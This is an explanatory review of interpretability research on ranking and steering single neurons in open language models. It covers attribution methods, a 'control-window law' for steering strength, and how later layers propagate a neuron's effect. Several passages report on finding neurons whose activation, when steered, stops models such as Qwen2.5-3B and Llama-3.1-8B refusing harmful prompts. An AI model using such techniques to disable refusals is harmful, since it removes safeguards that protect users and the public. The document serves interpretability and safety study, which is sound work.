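The three scores that take the least compute each rank a different neuron first. Gradient times activation ranks A first, the kind of steady neuron that zeroing makes look important. Attribution patching gets the effects of A and B exactly right but gives a score of zero to C, the neuron with the largest effect. The activation difference ranks C first, but only by luck, because C would get the same score if it had no effect on the output.

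### Neurons compared with learned features

The best evidence that attribution scores find neurons that matter comes from work on circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's units, with the connections between them, that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Many researchers considered neurons poor units for circuits because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* calls neurons "polysemantic and difficult-to-interpret" and uses features from sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a much longer list. The sum only approximates the vector, so some of the model's computation ends up in an error term.

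*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested the two kinds of unit on the same task. Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the verb that agrees with the subject, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers scored the units on 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. They took the highest-scoring units as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs.

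The test uses mean ablation and four average margins between the right verb and the wrong one. Let F be the margin of the intact model and N the margin with every unit at its average. Let C be the margin when only the circuit works normally, and R the margin when everything except the circuit does. Then

faithfulness = (C − N) / (F − N)

completeness = (R − N) / (F − N)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, if F = 5, N = 1, C = 4.8 and R = 1.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. This means the circuit alone reproduces nearly all of the model's performance on the task, and the model without the circuit reproduces almost none of it.

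When Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse-autoencoder features. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than feature circuits. Earlier comparisons also put neurons at a disadvantage because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down-projection has mixed the neurons together. Circuits of those coordinates had to be about 100 times as large.

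Agreement is a simple task with fixed sentence patterns, and a circuit of 200 neurons does not show what any one of them can do. In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues tested smaller groups of neurons. They gave the instruct version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, RelP picked out 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups by apparent meaning. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states.

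They then took the neuron with the highest score in the "say a capital" group and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most of them, at least one factor made the model name the state instead of its capital. They had therefore used a gradient-based score to find a single neuron that could change the answer, and they did not have to shift its activation by more than its original value.

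### An audit on refusal

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested the rankings themselves, using rows of weight matrices as the units. Most of the rows that mattered for refusal belong to the gate and up matrices, and zeroing one of these rows sets a neuron's activation to zero on every prompt. Rows of the other matrices do not correspond to neurons. A row of the down-projection, for example, computes one coordinate of the MLP's output.

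In the first part of the audit, they ranked all the rows of five base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families by several scores. They zeroed the lowest-ranked rows, which a good ranking would make nearly harmless, and separately the highest-ranked ones. They measured the damage as perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about real text. A perplexity of 66 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing at random among 66 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 30% of the rows gave these results:

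| Score | Agreement between rankings from 8 and 128 text samples | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weight size × typical input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

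The attribution scores were far better at identifying dispensable rows. The other two scores gave almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, but they misidentified many necessary rows as dispensable. A ranking can be stable because it depends on something that hardly varies, such as the size of the weights, but may have little to do with the output.

Eswar and colleagues summarize each ranking by the difference between its two perplexities, and LRP has the largest difference. This is a weak way to compare the attribution scores, because a model with a perplexity of 1.4 million is as useless as one with 8.3 million, and LRP did eight times worse than integrated gradients at finding dispensable rows. Even the best ranking left the model badly damaged. With the combined score, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.392 accuracy on eight standard tests, where random guessing gives about 0.28.

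The second part tries to add refusals. In four instruct models, the researchers scored rows by how much more they pushed against refusal on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, lowered the scores of rows that matter for ordinary text, and zeroed the top-scoring rows. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on prompts about hate and crime rose to between 82% and 95%. The unedited model had refused at most 49% of prompts in any of the five harm categories. Refusals of the matched harmless prompts stayed at or below 8%.

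Ranking rows by average activation had the opposite effect, lowering the refusal rate on hateful prompts from 49% to 12%. On hate, crime and medical prompts, the rows chosen by LRP gave refusal rates of 81%, 93% and 77%, while random rows from the same layers gave 27%, 26% and 0.3%. The effect therefore depends on which rows are chosen, as well as on their depth in the network.

But the edits were large, and their side effects show that these sets of rows are not very specific to refusal. For hate and crime, the edits zeroed 1% to 2% of all rows, and 2% of Llama-3.1-8B is more than 18,000 rows. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 points. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For medical and legal prompts, the edit needed so many rows that the model lost its mathematical ability.

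LRP and integrated gradients also chose mostly different rows. Of all the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both, in every model and category, yet both sets produced refusals. Integrated gradients worked better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, and the two methods were even on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are sufficient and don't claim that any of them is necessary. A high attribution score in these experiments is therefore evidence that a row can contribute to refusal, but not that refusal depends on it.

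### Four neurons that a gradient missed

Liu reached a very different conclusion about gradients after comparing two lists of candidate neurons in Qwen2.5-3B, where Liu already knew of four neurons that stop the model from refusing when steered. One list had the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores. The other had 19 neurons from a contrastive filter, which selects neurons whose activations differ greatly between harmful and harmless prompts and discards those likely to make the text incoherent. Liu then steered each neuron on 24 harmful prompts and counted the coherent responses that were not refusals.

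| | Gradient, top 20 | Contrastive filter, top 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Known controlling neurons found | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Coherent non-refusals, best single neuron | 6 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Coherent non-refusals, all neurons and prompts | 18 of 480 | 54 of 456 |
| Selected neurons that did nothing | 15 of 20 | 0 of 19 |

The neuron behind the 20 coherent non-refusals produced no actionable content in a separate check.

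The activation difference alone is much less precise than the filter. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu computed it for 301,056 neurons, and all six refusal neurons that had passed the steering tests ranked in the top 50. But steering the top-ranked neuron only ruined the text. Liu also rejected 18 other high-ranking candidates, 13 because steering them led to collapse or worked in the wrong direction, and five because the steered replies contained nothing actionable.

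The four-to-nothing result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four known Qwen neurons probably came from the same kind of search that later "recovered" them. Liu found candidates by comparing activations between contrasting prompts, except for a few that other researchers had published, and the published refusal neuron is in Llama. The other five Llama neurons probably came from this kind of search too. The published neuron is a fairer test, and the activation difference ranked it in the top 50. The best-neuron and inert-neuron counts are also less affected by this problem, because they do not depend on a list of known neurons.

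### Why a small push can have no effect

Liu's explanation starts from what happens when a neuron adds t × v to the residual stream r. For small t, the output score is approximately

M(r + t v) ≈ M(r) + α t + ½ β t²

The first-order coefficient α is v · ∇M, where ∇M is the direction in which a small change to the stream raises M fastest. Because raising the activation by one unit adds v to the stream, α equals the neuron's gradient ∂M/∂a. The second-order coefficient β is vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, and β measures how the gradient changes along v.

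If v is perpendicular to ∇M, α is zero, and so is every score that multiplies by the gradient at the starting point. The effect then comes from the β term, which grows with the square of t, so it is negligible for a small push but can be large for a big one.

A gated MLP neuron in a later layer can produce this pattern because it multiplies two readings of the stream. If we ignore normalization, a simple example is M = r₁ + r₂ × r₃, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the stream's coordinates. When the stream is at (1, 0, 0), the gradient of M is also (1, 0, 0). Adding t times one neuron's write vector, (−0.2, 0, 0), gives M = 1 − 0.2t. Adding t times another neuron's write vector, (0, 1, −1), gives M = 1 − t². The second neuron's derivative is zero at t = 0, but at t = 1 it lowers M from 1 to 0, while the first neuron lowers M only to 0.8.

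| Push t | M, write along the gradient | M, write at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −3 |
| 5 | 0 | −24 |

At a push of 0.1, the neuron that writes along the gradient has twice the effect of the one that writes at right angles to it. But the neuron at right angles brings M to zero at t = 1, while the one along the gradient needs a push five times as strong. Ranking by gradient therefore puts the two neurons in the wrong order for flipping the answer.

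Liu measured a similar effect in two neurons unrelated to refusal. The neuron that turns addition into multiplication ranked last of 61 neurons by gradient (α = −0.08) but first by β. The neuron that switches a Qwen model from English to Chinese ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient.

Another weakness of gradient rankings is that the top neurons tend to be ones that easily damage the text. Since α is a dot product with v, a longer write vector tends to give a larger gradient. A neuron with a longer write vector also reaches the coherence budget, the dose at which its write is as long as the stream, at a lower activation.

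*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) independently supports the general idea that the second-order term matters. Zhang and Wang used the same expansion to study errors in attribution patching. They divide the size of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate, which for a single neuron is |β t / 2α|. If this ratio is far below 1, the estimate is probably sound, and at about 1 the error can be as large as the estimate. The ratio becomes very large when α is close to zero, so it would flag a neuron like the one at right angles. They also found that most of the error comes from nonlinear steps in later layers, as in the example above. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

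The case that this explains the missing refusal neurons is weaker. Liu reports that the write vectors of two such neurons have cosines of 0.04 and 0.02 with the refusal readout direction. But two random directions in a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a great many neurons that control nothing would have cosines this small. Also, a neuron whose write vector is at right angles to the final readout lacks only a direct effect. Later layers could still turn a small write into a proportional change in the output, and the gradient would include that indirect effect.

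Liu's later analysis is also evidence against the simplest explanation of why gradients miss these neurons. Averaging the effects of positive and negative pushes had made the first-order effect of some neurons look smaller than it was. When Liu measured only pushes with the sign that changes the behaviour, the language neuron and two refusal neurons did have a first-order response.

β does not work for finding neurons either. Liu scored 200 neurons in two Qwen models by their curvature for arithmetic. Some scored up to six times as high as the addition neuron in Llama, but steering them did not change the operation. The second-order formula also failed to predict how strong a push a known neuron needs, and it gave geometrically impossible values for several refusal neurons. The expansion holds near t = 0, but a push that flips a behaviour usually has a t far from 0.

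### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments measure different things. Arora and colleagues and Eswar and colleagues mostly tested whether ablating groups of hundreds or thousands of units has an effect. Liu tested whether pushing one neuron, possibly far beyond its normal activation, changes the behaviour before the text becomes incoherent. A neuron can do well on either test and badly on the other. For instance, the neuron at right angles in the toy example does nothing if its activation never moves far in ordinary use.

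The scores also differ. Liu's ranking used the gradient of the next-token score along v. It leaves out the change in activation between two prompts, which attribution patching, integrated gradients and RelP all include. Liu did not test integrated gradients or gradients taken over a whole reply, and limits the claim accordingly. A next-token gradient is a particularly poor fit for the addition neuron, whose effect appears only after several tokens. The activation score that did badly in the refusal audit was the average size of the activation. It did not compare harmful and harmless prompts, so its failure is not evidence against Liu's contrastive filter.

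Liu's broader statement that gradient attribution "anti-predicts" control does conflict with the evidence. Arora and colleagues found their capital-city neuron by attribution, and scaling that one neuron changed most of the answers. The contrastive approach also doesn't always outperform gradient methods on the same test. Liu and colleagues compared their own score, which uses no gradients, with three gradient methods on six models. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing the top ten neurons picked by their score reduced the gap between the two groups of opening tokens by 56%, compared with 41% for the best gradient method. On Llama, the gradient methods did better. Liu's four-neuron result comes from a single Qwen model, so it may partly reflect the model family.

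Researchers can also make attribution more accurate without testing every neuron. Zhang and Wang add the second-order term to the estimate, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead patch 256 neurons per layer and measure the actual effects. They use some of these neurons as a representative sample to find the typical error, then correct the estimates for the neurons they did not patch. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the neurons with the largest estimates. Both methods improve estimates of the effect of giving a neuron its value from another prompt. Some neurons flip an answer only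 when pushed much harder, and researchers still have to apply that stronger push to find them.

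## How hard a neuron must be pushed before behaviour flips or text collapses

A push that steers the model through one neuron can ruin the text when applied through another. Write vectors and the residual streams that receive them vary in length, so adding 50 copies of a neuron's write vector may be a small change for one neuron and far too large for another. Liu argues that reports on single neurons conflict partly because researchers pick one fixed strength, overshoot, and call a neuron destructive when a smaller push would have steered the model. Liu instead measures each push relative to the length of the stream. The resulting "control-window law" is meant to predict whether any amount of a neuron's write vector will change the behaviour while keeping the text coherent.

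### From a dose to an angle

Let r be the residual stream at one token, just after the neuron's layer, and let v be the neuron's write vector. A dose of t changes the stream to

r(t) = r + t v

Suppose r and v are at right angles. Then r and t v are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new stream is the longest side. With ‖r‖ for the length of r, the cosine of the angle between the new stream and v is

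cos θ = t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²)

Dividing the top and bottom by ‖r‖ gives

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²), where g = t / B and B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

The coherence budget, B, is the dose at which the neuron's write vector is as long as the residual stream vector it is added to. The control coordinate is the cosine between the write vector and the stream after the push. It is 0 before the push, 0.71 when the dose equals B, and close to 1 when the write vector is much longer than the original stream vector.

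For example, if the stream has length 100 and the write vector has length 2, the budget is 50. Three doses then have these effects:

| Dose | Length of the write | g | Control coordinate | Rotation of the stream | Length of the new stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 17° | 104 |
| 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 27° | 112 |
| 75 | 150 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 56° | 180 |

The coordinate rises quickly at first and then levels off. Doubling the dose from 75 to 150 raises it only from 0.83 to 0.95.

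Liu measured the coordinate in six models, and it matched the formula to two decimal places at every dose. This confirms that the write vectors start out nearly perpendicular to the stream, as expected for most pairs of vectors in thousands of dimensions. The measurement checks the geometry but does not show how the model will behave.

A few neurons start at a different angle because their ordinary activations are large relative to their budgets. If the starting cosine is c, the formula becomes (c + g) / √(1 + 2cg + g²). With c = 0.24, a dose of 25 in the example gives a coordinate of 0.61 instead of 0.45. But for most neurons, ordinary activations use very little of the budget, far less than the doses in the table.

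### What normalization removes

A dose of 75 in the example makes the stream 80% longer, but the next block works on a normalized copy, which has a standard length whatever the dose. Liu concludes that only the rotation matters, so a single number is enough to describe the push.

That is exact for the next block but only approximate for the rest of the network, because the residual stream vector remains longer and the outputs of later blocks change its direction less.

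In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the effects of direction and length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They computed directions for sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness from average activations, and trained simple classifiers to detect each concept in the stream. Classifiers given only the stream's direction did almost as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only its length did little better than chance.

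They then rotated the stream to a chosen cosine with the concept direction and varied its length separately. At a cosine of 0.7, making the stream 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered task stayed within about 2.5 points. Expression of the concept depends on the angle, as Liu assumes, but text quality also depends on the length.

This does not undermine Liu's measurements, because when a method adds a perpendicular write vector, the stream's new angle determines its new length. At a coordinate of 0.7, the stream is always 40% longer than before. But the ceilings Liu measured may not apply to methods that rotate the stream without changing its length. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, strong rotations of this kind raised perplexity much more than additions that reached the same angle.

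The same dose also produces different angles at different tokens, because the stream's length varies. Liu measures that length once, on generic text, and uses it for the budget. If the stream in the example had length 80 at one token and 125 at another, a dose of 25 would give coordinates of 0.53 and 0.37. Aparin and Gaintseva found that stream lengths vary moderately in Llama and Qwen models and much more in Gemma, Google's family of open models.

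### The window in two harmless cases

Liu defines two points on the control coordinate. The trigger is the value at which the behaviour flips, and the collapse ceiling is the value at which the output degenerates into repetition or scrambled text. The law is that a neuron can control a behaviour coherently if and only if

trigger < collapse ceiling

Both values must be measured with the same sign of push, because adding the write vector and subtracting it shift the residual stream in opposite directions.

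The clearest example is the neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that turns addition into multiplication. Liu gave the model prompts such as "3 + 4 =" and steered it with increasing doses. At low doses the model added, but from a coordinate of about 0.3 it replied "3 × 4 = 12". The output began to break down at about 0.75, and Liu puts the ceiling at 0.84. With the stream and write vector of the earlier example, the window from 0.3 to 0.84 would correspond to doses of about 16 to 77. Scoring the replies needs no judgement because each contains either the product or the sum. The model multiplied even when the prompt opened with worked examples of addition.

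The neuron that switches Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese has a similar window, from 0.32 to 0.84. Within that window, the model answered all 12 test questions, such as "What is a computer?", in fluent Chinese, even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. For both neurons, subtracting the write vector changes the behaviour, but adding it does not.

Near the ceiling, the language neuron still makes the model produce Chinese characters, but they form repetitive nonsense. This output would pass a test that only counted Chinese characters, so Liu also measures how varied the text is. For English, Liu uses the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct and counts the text as collapsed when that share falls below 0.30. Chinese has no spaces between words, so Liu uses the share of distinct characters instead.

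The English threshold is lenient. A reply of 101 words has 100 adjacent pairs, and it passes if as few as 30 of them are distinct. Liu also notes that fluent text on the wrong subject passes. The ceiling therefore marks gross breakdown, and a reply may become useless at a smaller dose. Standard tests can also miss this decline. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-7B toward a personality trait damaged coherence before an instruction-following test showed any problem.

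How hard a neuron must be pushed depends on the behaviour. One neuron makes Qwen3.5-2B call every simple sum "mathematically impossible", but only when pushed to about 0.6 or more. The effect on refusal grows more gradually, reaching half its full size at about 0.45. These figures also depend on how many generated tokens the researcher reads, so each applies only to a particular reply length.

The text can flip suddenly even when the model's internal state changes steadily. Suppose the margin between two answers starts at 3 and falls by 0.1 for each unit of dose. Under greedy decoding, the model gives the first answer at a dose of 29 and the second at 31. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, found linear relationships of this kind between neurons' activations and outputs on a test of factual knowledge. Liu found that the language neuron and some of the refusal neurons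 instead had an S-shaped response, flat at small doses and then steep.

### Random neurons with the same budget

Whether behaviour flips depends on the direction of a neuron's write as well as its size. A long enough write from any neuron turns the stream by the same angle, so Liu tested whether the rotation alone could cause the flips. The test used ten random neurons from the arithmetic neuron's layer and ten from the language neuron's, all with similar budgets. On every prompt, the arithmetic neuron made its model multiply and the language neuron made its model reply in Chinese. None of the 20 random neurons did either on any prompt, and the models went on adding correctly or writing fluent English.

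Ten neurons per layer are too few to show how rare such directions are, since the 95% confidence interval allows up to 28% of the neurons in each layer to have a window. Liu's wider searches are better evidence on this. Among 1,200 neurons, Liu found none that reliably made a model sort lists in descending order when the prompt asked for ascending order. The best result was two of 12 lists, both of which began with their largest item, and many different neurons had the same effect on those two. For JSON, Liu scored 57,344 neurons in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B by how much they promoted an opening bracket, then generated text with the 24 highest-scoring neurons from each layer. One neuron made the output open with a brace on half its prompts, but none produced valid JSON on more than a quarter.

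The search that found the arithmetic and language neurons failed for two other harmless behaviours. Only some behaviours may have a neuron with a wide window.

### Why too large a push ruins the text

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, offer a mathematical reason to expect a useful range of doses with a breakdown above it. They study a simplified language model in which a push changes each token's score in proportion to the dose. Suppose three tokens start with scores of 4, 2 and −1, and each unit of dose adds 0, 1 and 2 to them:

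| Dose | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
| 3 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| 6 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

The second token's probability rises, peaks and falls as the push grows, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost every token in their model behaves this way. Only the tokens that the push favours most keep gaining probability. A large enough push makes them dominate whatever the prompt was, which would produce repetition. Tokens related to the target concept peak later than unrelated ones, so over some range of push strengths the steering works and the model can still produce a variety of words. Experiments on 11 language models supported the theory.

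The steering strength at which a token's probability peaks also depends on the prompt. If the same holds for single neurons, a single trigger and ceiling for each neuron are averages across prompts, and on some prompts behaviour will flip or text will collapse at a lower strength than on others.

Other kinds of steering show the same pattern. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward seven types of question. Larger pushes produced more questions of the intended type, but the largest pushes lowered fluency and format scores.

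Liu's contribution is to estimate where the breakdown comes. In each of eight models, Liu pushed 24 random neurons until the text collapsed and divided the collapse dose by the neuron's budget. The average of this ratio is the model's collapse coefficient. The formula for the control coordinate converts it into a ceiling:

| Model | Collapse coefficient | Equivalent ceiling | Participation ratio |
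|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 184 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 27.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

In seven of the models, text collapses when the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream is about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the stream vector itself. Gemma-3-4B's text already collapses when the added vector is still less than a third as long as the stream vector.

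Liu's explanation uses the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of coordinates that account for most of the stream's length. The usual formula is (Σxᵢ²)² / Σxᵢ⁴. It equals 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero, and n if n coordinates are equal and the rest are zero. In Gemma the ratio is 1.1, so one coordinate accounts for nearly all of the stream's length. The remaining coordinates, which the model uses for most of its computation, have a much smaller combined length, so a write that is small compared with the whole stream can overwhelm them.

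The arithmetic fits. With a participation ratio of 1.1, the largest coordinate holds about 95% of the squared length, and everything else together is only about 22% as long as the full stream. A write 0.31 times the length of the full stream is then about 1.4 times the length of the rest, close to the ratio at which the other models collapse. (Because Liu rounds the participation ratio, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.)

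But the participation ratio explains little of the variation among the other models. Phi-3.5-mini has the second-lowest ratio and is about as robust as Qwen3-4B. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between ratio and coefficient is 0.67 (not statistically significant), and it falls to 0.5 without Gemma.

A second obstacle in Gemma is that it normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which limits the effect of raising one neuron's activation, however high it goes. Liu pinned four Gemma neurons at a range of values, and the coordinate never passed 0.19. Adding the write vector directly to the stream avoids the limit, but the text collapses at about 0.3. In the Llama and Qwen models Liu tested, pinning a neuron and adding its write vector had the same effect.

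Neurons within a model also vary. In the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the collapse coefficient is roughly 30% of its average, and the budget explains between 40% and 76% of the variation in collapse doses. Part of the remaining variation probably comes from the direction in which a neuron writes. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that steering along certain "sharp", or high-curvature, directions produced incoherent text 70% to 100% of the time. The sign of the push also matters, since in *Steering at the Source*, pushing a model toward an extreme persona ruined the text at smaller doses than pushing it toward a neutral one. The control coordinate does not take direction into account, so it cannot explain either result.

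### Fifteen predictions

Liu tested the law on 15 refusal neurons from five models, none of which had been used to develop it. Before steering them, Liu recorded a predicted ceiling for 14 of the neurons, based on the model and the depth of the layer. The predicted trigger was 0.45 for nearly all of them, the typical value for refusal. Liu also labelled each neuron open if some dose should stop the refusals coherently, or closed if none should. Liu recorded no ceiling for the remaining neuron, which was expected to be an artifact because a fixed push had only ruined the model's output.

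Eleven of the 15 verdicts were right. Ten of the neurons were open, so always guessing "open" would have been right ten times. Guessing "open" for every model except Gemma would have been right 12 times. That rule relies on Liu's finding that Gemma collapses early, but it needs no calculation for individual neurons.

Liu treats the ceilings as the main result because the verdicts did only slightly better than the simple guess. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), and by 0.07 in the first 80% of each model's layers.

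These errors are small, but guessing 0.83 for every neuron outside Gemma and 0.30 for every neuron in it also gives an average error of 0.14. In the first 80% of layers, the same guesses give an average error of 0.05, slightly better than Liu's predictions. The test therefore supports the claim that text collapses at a similar multiple of the budget for many neurons, but it does not show that Liu can predict the differences between neurons in the same model.

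Cosines also understate the prediction errors, because they level off at high doses. Liu predicted that pushing one Llama neuron would make the text collapse at a cosine of 0.82, but it collapsed at 0.64, which is a dose 42% lower than predicted.

The four wrong verdicts had different causes:

- Two neurons near the end of their networks never changed the behaviour, probably because too few layers remained to act on the write.
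- One neuron had a weak effect that fell just short of Liu's threshold.
- The suspected artifact turned out to have a clean window once Liu used smaller doses with the right sign.

The last case is good evidence for measuring doses against a budget. A researcher with one fixed dose would have dismissed that neuron.

Liu also said in advance that either of two results would refute the law: a neuron with a trigger below its predicted ceiling but no coherent control at any dose, or a neuron whose text collapsed far below its predicted ceiling. Liu reports that none of the 15 met either condition. But one of the two neurons near the end of a network had a predicted ceiling of 0.74 and collapsed at 0.27, which looks like a case of the second. Liu classes this neuron as "decoupled", meaning that it has no trigger to reach, and does not count it against the law.

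Another neuron first seemed to contradict the inequality, with a trigger of 0.67 and a ceiling of 0.57. Liu measured it again and found that the text had collapsed when the neuron was pushed in the direction that does not affect refusal. In the other direction, the behaviour flipped at about 0.40 and the text stayed coherent to the end of the tested range. The correction is reasonable, but Liu made it after the outcome was known. The main results keep the original numbers.

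### How much the law predicts

Liu acknowledges that the inequality is close to a definition. If the behaviour flips at a lower dose than the one that collapses the text, then at some dose in between, the behaviour has flipped and the text is intact. That is what "coherent control" means, so no experiment could contradict the law. The law is informative only to the extent that someone can predict the two doses before measuring them.

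The ceiling is partly predictable, but the trigger is not. Liu correctly predicted an open window for nine held-out neurons, and their measured triggers ranged from 0.22 to 0.70, so the typical value of 0.45 is a poor guide to any one neuron's trigger.

Liu also tried to predict triggers from the model's response to pushes too small to change the behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average response was 0.16 for neurons known to control refusal and 0.13 for random neurons from the same layers. In Llama, the figures were 0.13 and 0.12. One random neuron responded more strongly than three of the four known ones. At present, the only way to find a neuron's trigger is to push it harder until the behaviour flips or the text collapses.

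The neurons were also curated, according to Liu, to state and test the law, and even the 15 held-out neurons were already candidates for controlling refusal. We therefore can't infer from the 11 correct verdicts how often the law would be right about neurons picked at random, most of which presumably control nothing.

Liu cites no independent replication of the law, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest outside support is for the weaker claim that neurons' write vectors can steer a model effectively. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, and found that these neurons' write vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do. They did not test Liu's triggers or ceilings.

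### One direction, several behaviours

A single direction can have several triggers, each for a different behaviour, whereas Liu's account gives each neuron one trigger for one behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector to steer a model toward four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. At each of these strengths, the vector steers toward only the matching task. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

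Pushing harder along Hewitt's vector produces a different behaviour, rather than a stronger version of the same one. This conflicts with the hypothesis in Hewitt's title, that models represent concepts as directions and that a longer vector means more of the same concept.

One objection is that Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with exactly this property, so they may be unlike anything the model uses. Hewitt replies that the usual steering vectors, computed by subtracting average activations, are not obviously more natural, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define it. The objection still matters for neurons, because training fixes a neuron's write vector for reasons unrelated to Hewitt's tasks. The experiment shows that a direction can have several effects, but not how often a neuron's write vector does.

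Liu's experiments could easily miss such cases because each sweep of doses tests for one behaviour, such as mentioning a product or replying in Chinese. A different effect at another dose would count as no change unless it made the text repetitive. Some evidence also suggests that the size of a neuron's activation matters in ordinary use. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that neurons that respond strongly to one concept also respond to others, and that their activations for different concepts often fall into ranges with little overlap.

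In ordinary text, Liu's Llama neuron barely changes the direction of the residual stream, and it may contribute to something unrelated to multiplication. It would therefore be a mistake to call it a "multiplication neuron" just because a large push makes the model multiply.

Successful steering is also weak evidence of what other vectors represent. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B into features. If a vector encoded its concept, the matching feature should have been among its largest components, but it was in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time.

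## How later layers pass on, dilute or cancel one neuron's effect

Pushing a neuron changes the residual stream in one layer, but the model computes its answer only after the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a neuron halfway through the network is followed by 16 layers, which contain 32 attention and MLP blocks. These blocks can amplify the neuron's write, cancel it or be unaffected by it, so two neurons that turn the stream by the same angle can have very different effects on the answer.

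### From the neuron to the next token

A write travels to the output in four steps:

1. The neuron adds its write to the stream at one token, where it stays unless a later block opposes it.
2. Each later block works on a normalized copy of the stream. The longer the whole stream is, the smaller the write is in that copy.
3. Later MLP blocks at the same token respond to the altered input with different activations, and attention blocks can carry the change to later tokens. Both add their altered outputs to the stream.
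4. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream again and computes the token scores. Whatever remains of the original write changes the scores directly, and the altered outputs of later blocks change them indirectly.

For example, suppose a neuron adds 2 units along some direction, and each unit directly raises the score of "Paris" by 0.5. The direct effect is 2 × 0.5 = +1. Each unit also raises a later neuron's activation by 0.8, and each unit of that activation adds 1.5 to the score, so the indirect effect is 2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = +2.4. The total effect is +3.4.

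The total effect also depends on the order of the layers. Suppose we add an "eraser", a neuron that removes 60% of whatever lies along the direction. If it comes after the amplifying neuron, only the direct effect shrinks, to 0.4, and the total is 2.8. If it comes before, both effects shrink, and the total is 1.36.

For a small push, the change in the final stream is

(I + Jₙ) × … × (I + J₂) × (I + J₁) × v

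where I leaves a vector unchanged and Jₖ describes how the output of the k-th later block responds to a small change in its input. Multiplying this out gives one term for every possible route. The term v is the direct effect, and J₃J₁v is the route on which the first block responds to the write and the third block responds to the first. With 32 blocks there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, routes. A neuron in the next-to-last layer has two blocks after it and only four routes, and a neuron in the last layer has only the direct one.

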